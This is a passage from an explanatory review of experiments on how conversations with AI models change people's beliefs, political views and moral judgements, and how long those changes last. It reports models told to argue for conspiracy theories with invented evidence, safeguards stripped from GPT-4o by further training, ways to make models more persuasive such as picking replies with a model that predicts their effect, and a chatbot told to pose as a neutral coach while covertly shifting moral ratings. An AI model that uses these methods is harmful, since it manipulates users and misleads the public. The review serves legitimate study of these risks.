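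People who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference, but the participants were mostly middle-aged or older, with an average age of 59 in the first two experiments, so the results don't show how teenagers would react.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Although the average shifts were equal, arguing for a theory and arguing against one moved people differently. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory shifted 16% of participants by at least 40 points, but arguing for one shifted only 7% that far. False arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while true arguments against it persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. Debunking also produced more large shifts in the fourth experiment.

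Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing big changes of mind. The rating scale might explain part of the difference, though. Participants started at 55 on average. Only those who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only those who started at 40 or above could fall by 40, so more people probably had room for a large fall.

The corrections that followed the misleading conversations are better evidence for an advantage. The researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI with access to the whole exchange rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversations. The man who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended 10% sure.

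In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard the case against a theory also had this second conversation, and they kept their new views. So although the same speaker could persuade people of true and false things about equally well, checking the claims reversed only the false persuasion.

This is encouraging, but the conditions strongly favoured the correction. It came within minutes, from a model that had the exact claims to answer, and every participant had to go through it. Outside an experiment, someone who enjoyed a conversation and now trusts AI slightly more has no particular reason to ask for a second opinion. Nobody contacted the participants later, either, so it isn't known how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, or whether the correction's effect would have worn off.

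The participants were also all undecided, so the experiments don't show whether an AI could turn a firm sceptic into a believer. Any given conspiracy theory has many firm sceptics, so one can't assume that a whole population would shift by 12 or 20 points. On a new question, though, most people may be undecided.

### Telling a model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to use only truthful arguments and to aim for factual accuracy as well as persuasion. With this simple instruction, the model became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as effective at arguing against them.

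This happened for two reasons. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to. Often it started by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was only 64% as large as the ordinary model's.

But some of the effect remained, and false claims don't account for all of it. A speaker can mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them, a practice known as paltering. For example, governments have experimented with changing the weather, and a model arguing for chemtrails could mention this without explaining that the trails behind aircraft are mostly condensed water. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the models that were free to invent evidence still raised belief by about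 11 points. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to object to in many of these conversations.

An instruction like this also depends on whoever operates the model, and a government or company that wants to mislead people will leave it out. Whether a model refuses when told to mislead matters more, and in the fourth experiment one model usually did. When told to promote the conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. It still tried to promote the theory about a fifth of the time, so the phrase "almost entirely refused" in the paper's abstract is a slight overstatement. The other three models tried in 88% to 97% of conversations.

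Developers can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but not all of them do. Safeguards can also be removed. In the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards just by training it further.

Accuracy rules would put weaker limits on how a model could gradually change a society's values. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the participants' theories as false, so a model that stuck to the facts usually had to argue against them. If a model instead discussed whether the law should protect the interests of AI systems, an accuracy rule could stop it from inventing studies about machine suffering but couldn't determine how much weight such suffering deserves. The model could argue for either side without saying anything false.

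### What people would pass on

A belief can reach people who never had the conversation only if someone repeats it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each. To avoid spreading conspiracy theories, the researchers did not ask anyone to publish a post.

Here debunking had a clear advantage. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would probably post in support of it dropped by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for it, the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. With Gemini there was no reliable change. Counting only conversations in which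 the model did as instructed, debunking changed what people would share about three times as much as promoting a theory did. (The paper also gives a ratio of 28, but that includes all the conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to mislead anyone.)

Differences in belief can't explain this, because both kinds of conversation changed private belief by nearly the same amount. Debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when they still believed it. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately consider likely, perhaps because spreading a false story can damage their reputation.

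If people behave the same way in reality, false beliefs picked up from an AI would spread more slowly than true ones. That would limit the effect of misleading conversations on other people, but not on those who had them. However, the posts were hypothetical, and people may be less guarded when they pass ideas on to friends and children.

The caution may also be specific to conspiracy theories, because they are embarrassing to repeat. People persuaded that "AI systems make fairer decisions than officials do" would risk much less embarrassment and might repeat the claim freely. Embarrassment also tends to fade as a view becomes more common, so people would hold back less as a belief spread.

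## Conversations about policies and candidates

Political opinions are probably a better guide than beliefs about conspiracy theories to how conversation might change what a society values. Few people are embarrassed to say what they think about rent control or a presidential candidate, and political disagreements are harder to settle by fact-checking.

The largest study of these conversations is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The study had 42,357 individual participants. The paper's figure of 76,977 counts people once for each experiment they joined. Kobi Hackenburg is also the first author of the paper on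 the later contest with expert human persuaders.

Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they averaged seven over about nine minutes. The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking with it. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its written message. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and conversation increased this by 3.6 points, or 52%. A short text that could be printed on a leaflet therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

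In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction, but their studies were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

### What makes a model more persuasive

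Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Effect with it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected from the trend across models) | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted effect, open models | 7.3 | 9.6 |
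| Choosing each reply for its predicted effect, commercial models | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations, open models | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 8.9 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. Size made no reliable difference among commercial models, which companies train in their own ways. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

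The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in the later stages of training, when a developer shapes how a model behaves. If OpenAI was not trying to make the newer version more persuasive, then a developer can make a model more persuasive by accident, and a routine update may leave hundreds of millions of people talking with a more persuasive model.

The most successful method for deliberately making a model more persuasive used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each step, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. Simply training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

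In a July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that picking replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But a version of GPT-4o picked the replies, so a laptop alone could not have produced this result.

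### Knowing the listener helps little

Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to have swayed votes by targeting people's psychological profiles, many people have feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. In the most thorough versions, the model had the participant's initial rating, their explanation of it and nine other details, such as age, education and party. Personalization increased the persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1.

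This fits earlier results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

However, even a model with no background information can respond to what the listener writes, so the experiments measured only the effect of adding background information to conversations that were already partly personalized. Over months of private conversation, an assistant or companion might also learn much more about someone than the nine details provided about a stranger.

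The weak effect of personalization is only partly reassuring. If people differed greatly in which arguments moved them, tailoring arguments to each person should have helped a lot. Since it didn't, much the same arguments apparently work on most people, so a slanted system could push millions of users in the same direction without knowing anything about them.

### More facts, more persuasion

Each model had one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Some were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views before offering arguments. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as it could.

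Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

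But the researchers did not directly control the number of claims. An instruction to use facts might also make a model's replies longer or its tone more confident, and either could be what persuades people.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues provide stronger evidence from experiments on national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned some participants to an AI that was told to avoid facts and evidence. That instruction reduced the effect on candidate preference from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Facts, or at least claims that sound like facts, evidently account for much of the effect.

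These experiments don't show whether someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes weighs each one or takes the number of claims as a sign that the AI knows its subject. The first could be good news, because a reasonable person should give weight to relevant evidence.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check all 466,769 claims from their conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

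- When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate overall than the older version, by about 13 percentage points.
- Picking the most persuasive replies lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points.

Imitating successful conversations, which did not make models more persuasive, made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate.

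Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a cause of persuasion. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it did not become more persuasive. This test is weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiments on conspiracy theories, in which models invented far more, also support this explanation.

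If falsehoods are a by-product, a developer could in principle remove them and keep most of the persuasive effect. But rewarding a model for changing minds is enough to produce falsehoods, even if nobody intends to mislead people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using all the methods together. They selected the 500 conversations whose model, instructions and training should have made them most persuasive. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed 26.1 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

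### Three elections and a ballot measure

Opinions about candidates should be harder to change than opinions about policies, since people often have long-standing party loyalties. Lin and colleagues had American, Canadian and Polish participants talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the AI was told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the participant's views. In another experiment, about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

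| Vote | Participants | Gap between people who heard opposite sides (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024: Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025: Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 |
| Polish president, 2025: Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 |

The gaps in the table are not comparable with the 9.4 points in the UK study. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people an AI tried to persuade with a control group, while each gap in the table is between two groups that an AI pushed in opposite directions. A single conversation moved people only about half as far as the gap. In Poland, for example, the AI that argued for Nawrocki moved participants 5.2 points towards him.

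The averages also combine a candidate's supporters, who had little room to move further, with opponents, who moved more. In the US, the AI arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, called the US result "not a huge effect" in Scientific American.

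The most likely reason for the smaller effect in the US is that Americans had already made up their minds. A referee notes in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that Trump in particular inspires strong opinions that people often assume are hard to change. The data fit this explanation, since a statistical model based mainly on people's opinions before the conversation accounts for 94% of the variation in their opinions afterwards in the US, and for 79% in Canada and Poland.

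But the experiments also differed in other ways. Some of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, whereas the Canadian and Polish ones focused on the policy issue that mattered most to the participant. The researchers used a different mix of AI models in the later experiments. Nobody has varied how well people know a candidate while keeping everything else the same.

The Massachusetts result supports the explanation, since few people had spent years arguing about psychedelics. Leaving out people with extreme views must have increased the gap, but even strong opponents of the measure ended up 15 points more favourable than a control group. Among people without extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure also ended up 9 points more favourable to legalizing drugs in general than those who heard the case against, but the two groups hardly differed on cannabis,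 which Americans have debated for decades.

If this pattern holds, conversation with AI will change opinions most on questions that a society has only begun to discuss, such as the legal status of AI systems. But opinions that change easily in one conversation may change back just as easily in the next.

### Less accurate arguments for the right

In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-leaning candidates, even though it was instructed to stick to facts. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". If rival campaigns used the same model in the same way, one side's audience would hear more false claims, even if neither campaign had asked for any.

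The estimated size of the imbalance depends on fact-checking by another AI model. Some of its ratings were straightforward. It gave 25 out of 100 to the claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan, because she had dropped that position. Other passages contained little to check. The model gave 0 to both a passage praising Trump's integrity and one praising Harris's transparency, and described both as biased. Scores like these partly reflect how one-sided the model rated a passage to be, so a political slant in the model could make one candidate's case look less accurate than it was.

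### What a stated voting intention shows

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the conversations changed people's answers. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted without changing their minds. This probably explains only a small part of the effect, because people whose AI avoided facts had the same reason to please the researchers but changed their answers much less.

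The conversations softened opinions and also changed some intended votes, which a small average shift in opinion need not do. Lin and colleagues report whom participants said they would vote for if the election were held that day. The share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after participants talked with an AI that argued for her, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with one that argued for him. In Canada, the increases were about 5 points for Carney and 7 for Poilievre.

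In the US, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference had lasted. They based this on whether the people whose preferences had shifted still held their new positions. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly gives 26%, but the remaining difference between them is small enough to be chance. The estimate of a third is more precise, but it lacks the full protection of random assignment. The paper's supplement lists a follow-up only for the US, so there is no equivalent figure for the larger shifts in Canada and Poland.

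The researchers also recorded only how people intended to vote, not whether or how they voted. Other experiments have found that changes in attitude predict changes in behaviour poorly. Outside a paid survey, voters would also have to be willing to discuss politics with an AI at length, which Hackenburg and colleagues call a "critical bottleneck".

As a rough calculation, suppose that a month before the election, a tenth of American voters talk with an AI that favours Harris. The conversation raises her share among them by 2.1 percentage points, and half of that effect lasts until the vote, as Lin and colleagues estimate for intentions to vote for her. Her national share then rises by 0.1 × 2.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1 percentage points, or one voter in a thousand. That could decide a very close election but would not transform a country's politics.

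The calculation also assumes that the AI is trying to win votes. Every persuasive model in these experiments had instructions to argue for one side, but most people who ask an assistant about an election have not chosen one with such instructions. The results therefore show what AI can do when told to persuade, but they provide little evidence about which way, if any, an ordinary assistant pushes its users.

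## Ten months later: how fast the change fades and what repetition adds

Participants gave nearly all the ratings described so far within minutes of a conversation. The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Its four experiments included 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking with a human or an AI.

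### The contest with human experts

In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

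The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, moved listeners by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The debaters were 6.0 points less persuasive than AI, and the canvassers, who took part in the third experiment, were 5.9 points less persuasive. No individual human did better than the AI average.

The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested a restricted AI, which wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and waited about as long to send them. The models kept to a set length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the instructions every day to bring the average length close to the debaters'.

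| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and listeners rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much as these ratings. AI's lead therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a given time, which fits the earlier results on information density. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show how much each matters.

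The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The set-up suited AI in some ways. Everyone typed, and humans couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than a champion debater.

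The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report, though giving away part of an unexpected pound costs very little.

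### What was left

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, ended there. In September the researchers invited all the listeners back. Of those in the three policy experiments, 2,782 rated the same statements again five to ten months after their conversations, with a median gap of ten months.

| Persuader | Effect immediately (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Plausible range at follow-up |
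|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The immediate effects differ slightly from the earlier ones because they cover only the conversations that people rated again.

AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. AI kept 14% of its original effect and the humans kept 5%, but both figures are too uncertain to establish that opinions formed with an AI last longer. The humans could have kept as much as 1.9 points, a quarter of their original effect, and AI could have kept anywhere from 3% to 26% of its original 12.9 points.

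The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. When participants received another £1, those who had talked with the AI or a canvasser did not give measurably more than the control group. A conversation can evidently get people to do something once without making them more inclined to do it again.

The remaining 1.9-point effect on opinions is further evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect produced by such answers would have almost disappeared months later. They also had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', because AI's long, rapid messages give people little chance to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up showed no sign of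 faster fading.

Again, the average doesn't show how many people changed. If one listener in twenty had moved by 38 points and the rest had returned to where they began, the average would still be 1.9 points, but a small group of lasting converts would remain, and they might persuade others.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to a plan beforehand, but they reused the statistical methods they had preregistered for the experiments. People who had talked with AI were about as likely to return for the follow-up as people who had talked with humans.

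### Different subjects, different rates of fading

In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with an AI for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Discussing Republicans made participants 9.75 points warmer towards them than discussing cats and dogs did. A week later, about a third of the effect remained, and it was concentrated among extreme partisans.

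| Subject of the conversation | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the participant believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
| How Republicans think (Democrats only) | 1 week | About a third |
| UK policy, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Harris or Trump | More than 1 month | 26–33% |
| UK policy, with newer models | 5–10 months | 14% |

The conspiracy theories stand out, possibly because everyday life works against some changes of mind more than others. A Democrat who has warmed to Republicans goes back to the same news and the same friends, and soon hears the usual complaints about Republicans. Someone who has given up an obscure theory about the twin towers may rarely hear anyone defend it. If this is right, retention depends partly on what people hear afterwards and would be highest for views that hardly anybody argues against. But the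 studies also differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

One can still ask what sort of curve the policy results suggest. The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same share of its strength every month. In their earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 39% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, taking the middle of their two estimates. If 39% of that remained after the next month, and so on, the share left after ten months would be

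0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

or less than 0.01%. AI's 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, whereas the follow-up found 1.9 points. Some people came back after only five months, but for them the same calculation leaves just 0.9%, which is still below the bottom of the plausible range. So if the two studies are comparable at all, the effect fades quickly at first and much more slowly later, and a small part of it may persist.

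The two retention figures are only roughly comparable because they come from studies that used different models, policy positions and participants. Even if the studies had matched perfectly, two figures could not establish what happens after the tenth month. Retention could level off at 14% and stay there for life. It could also keep falling, but ever more slowly. One such curve (39% × months⁻⁰·⁴⁵) fits both figures and gives about 5% after ten years and 3% after thirty. The difference matters a good deal for a change that is supposed to take generations.

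To measure how a change in opinion fades over time, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, did this with Americans who talked for a few minutes with GPT-3.5. The model argued for legalizing the buying and selling of kidneys, an idea with far more support among economists than among the public. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Everyone rated the idea on a scale from 1 to 9 before the task, immediately after it, and again 1, 7 and 18 weeks later.

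Support among people who talked with the AI rose by a little over half a step. After 18 weeks, those who were still taking part were 0.32 steps above where they had started, and the control group was 0.04 steps below. Sheen concludes that conversation with AI can change attitudes in the long term.

That conclusion relies on comparing the persuaded group with its own earlier ratings, but the comparison that matters is with the control group. The two groups differed clearly immediately afterwards and after one week, but at 7 and 18 weeks the difference could have been chance. Concluding that the effect had vanished would be just as wrong, because the data didn't show a reliable decline over time either. Only 350 of the 632 participants were left at 18 weeks, about 85 of them in the control group, and the experiment was too small to distinguish an effect that lasts from one that fades.

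In a second experiment, about kidney markets and free trade, Sheen asked people a week later what they remembered. Those who remembered the conversation vividly had shifted more, but accurate memory of the argument made no difference. This is only a correlation, and people who had changed their minds may have found the conversation more memorable. But it suggests that someone can keep an opinion after forgetting the reason for it. If the reason later turned out to be false, she might not realize that her opinion was based on it.

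### Adding up many conversations

An experiment with one conversation is a poor model of someone who uses an AI every day. A simple way to extend the results is to add up what is left of every conversation she has had:

total shift today = the sum, over all past conversations, of (immediate effect × retention at that conversation's age)

Suppose that each conversation moves her 10 points towards the same view. Of these, 39% are left after one month, and 14% never fade. If she has one conversation a year, then after ten years, just before the next one is due, she has shifted by

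10 × 10 × 0.14 = 14 points.

If she has one conversation a month, there are 120 of them, and the lasting parts alone come to

120 × 10 × 0.14 = 168 points.

The most recent conversations, whose effects have not finished fading, add three or four more. That total is impossible because the scale has only 100 points. The calculation assumes that the hundredth conversation has as much effect as the first, and no evidence supports that assumption.

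The lasting 14% is also an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the effect shrank to 39% of its size every month, the effect of a yearly conversation would be gone before the next one. Monthly conversations would keep her about 6 points above her starting position for as long as they continued, but the shift would never grow, and it would soon disappear if she stopped.

There are other ways in which conversations could combine. Perhaps a new conversation only renews the effect of the last one, like a second coat of the same paint. Or perhaps each one closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to full agreement. If she starts at 40, there are 60 points left to go, so a lasting shift of 1.4 points closes 2.3% of the distance. The next conversation would close 2.3% of what remained, and so on. Keeping the assumption that 14% lasts, the possibilities after ten years look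 like this:

| How conversations combine | Shift with one a year (points) | Shift with one a month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each one only renews the last | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Each one closes 2.3% of the remaining distance | 13 | 56 |
| Effects add up without limit | 14 | 172 (impossible) |

With monthly conversations, the outcome ranges from a shift that few people would notice to almost complete conversion, even though the immediate effect and the retention are the same in every row. How the effects of repeated conversations combine could therefore matter much more than whether an AI moves people 10 points or 12 in one conversation.

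Several things could keep the effect near the low end. An AI may repeat itself, and the people who are easiest to persuade will have shifted their views after the first few conversations. Others will get tired of the subject and change it. Conversations with AI may also replace newspapers and arguments with friends that would have pushed in the same direction, in which case the formula counts influence that would have happened anyway. On the other hand, an AI that remembers earlier conversations can bring new arguments each time and answer the objection that kept someone from being persuaded last time. People may also come to trust it more, as Barnes expected.

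How often people talk with AI probably deserves more attention than how persuasive the AI is. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, across digital content, how often people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is. In their contest, AI was less than twice as persuasive as champion debaters, while people's use of AI ranges from never to several times a day.

To find out which row of the table is closest to the truth, researchers could randomly assign people to have either one conversation or many about the same issue, give a control group equally many neutral conversations, and survey everyone again a year later. The contest with human experts doesn't test repetition in this way. Its listeners had nearly three conversations each on average, but within each experiment they discussed a new issue every time. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations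 sustain or compound the effect.

### Four weekly conversations with the same AI

The closest thing to such an experiment is *Talk2AI*, the Italian project mentioned earlier. In spring 2025, each participant had four conversations, one week apart, with the same model and on the same topic. The researchers randomly assigned each participant GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a model from the French company Mistral. (The project's two papers name different Mistral models, one of them very small.) The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics.

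Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their own position and exchanged ten messages with the AI in each session. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 100 how strong their original arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic.

In a separate paper reporting the results, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that people's conviction mostly stayed about the same. Those who were highly convinced of their original arguments rarely became much less so. The typical rating moved up or down by about 10 points from one week to the next. If each conversation had worn away a little more conviction, ratings should have declined steadily over the four weeks.

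Yet many participants reported that the conversations had changed their views considerably. These findings can both be true because the question was how much their views had changed, not in which direction, so someone who came away more worried about the climate could report a large change. People can also feel that they have learned a lot without changing sides.

This is some evidence against rapid accumulation, but it is weak, for several reasons:

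- There was no group without AI conversations about the topic, so nobody knows how the ratings would have changed anyway.
- Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation. If that conversation had moved them a long way and the others had done nothing, the ratings would look just as stable.
- The models weren't trying to win people over to a chosen position. Hidden instructions told them to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and to keep to the subject.
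- The website encouraged participants to challenge the AI, for example by asking whether it was sure, which may have made them harder to persuade.
- Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 29% ended up in the final data. The others may have reacted differently to being argued with every week.

Participants who trusted language models more also reported more change, as did agreeable people, extraverts and people who enjoy thinking hard. These are correlations between personality and self-reported change, and a trusting person may be more willing to credit the AI with having changed her mind, whether or not it did. The correlations therefore don't establish the conclusion Carrillo and colleagues state in their title, that AI can persuade only people with a certain psychological profile.

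If the link with trust is real, it matters because trust can grow. Someone an AI barely influences in the first month might be easier to influence after a year of getting good advice from it about other things. Four weeks of arguing about one topic is probably too short to test this.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

Much of the concern about slow change is about values, which may change differently from policy opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes a laboratory experiment at the University of Hong Kong with 53 participants, whose average age was 23. They read about eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After each rating they spoke with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their judgement in four of the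 conversations and chatted about a harmless subject, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. After each conversation they rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot had instructions to pose as a neutral "dialogue coach" and hide which way it was pushing participants, so this was closer to manipulation than to open persuasion. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot. The researchers take this to mean that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, though the study didn't ask them directly.

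If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. Judgements moved in the intended direction and seemed to stay there:

| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
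| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The abstract says that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the paper's statistical tests showed no reliable difference between the ratings straight after the conversation and those two weeks later.

The design also makes it hard to tell persuasion from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to move towards the middle when people rate again. Someone who gives an act an 8 on a day when she feels stern might well give it a 7 on another day, without having talked to anyone. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so in the persuaded group this drift looks exactly like successful persuasion. It doesn't show in the last row of the table, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up cancel out.

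The researchers knew about this problem and, in a supplement, split the control ratings into high and low ones. Over the few minutes of the conversation, only the persuaded ratings fell, so the immediate effect looks real. By two weeks, the high control ratings had also fallen significantly, while the persuaded ones stayed about where they were. The paper presents this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but the later fall in the control ratings must have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The supplement doesn't report how large a gap remained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect survived even two weeks.

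Nor does the experiment say anything about repetition. Participants had eight conversations, but each act came up only once.

Participants also rated how severely the person in each story deserved to be punished. Straight after the conversation, their answers had moved slightly in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Two weeks later, the overall difference from the control conversations was gone, although people whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter favoured harsher punishment than at the start. This result is hard to interpret because that group had only 26 people and their answers were subject to the same drift towards the middle. The chatbot was instructed to change how immoral an act seemed and had no instructions about punishment, so its influence may not have extended much beyond the question it was arguing about.

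## Everyday use: who has these conversations, and what happens to their views

Ordinary users choose whether to talk to an AI and what to talk about, unlike the paid participants in most experiments so far. They usually want help with something other than their opinions.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

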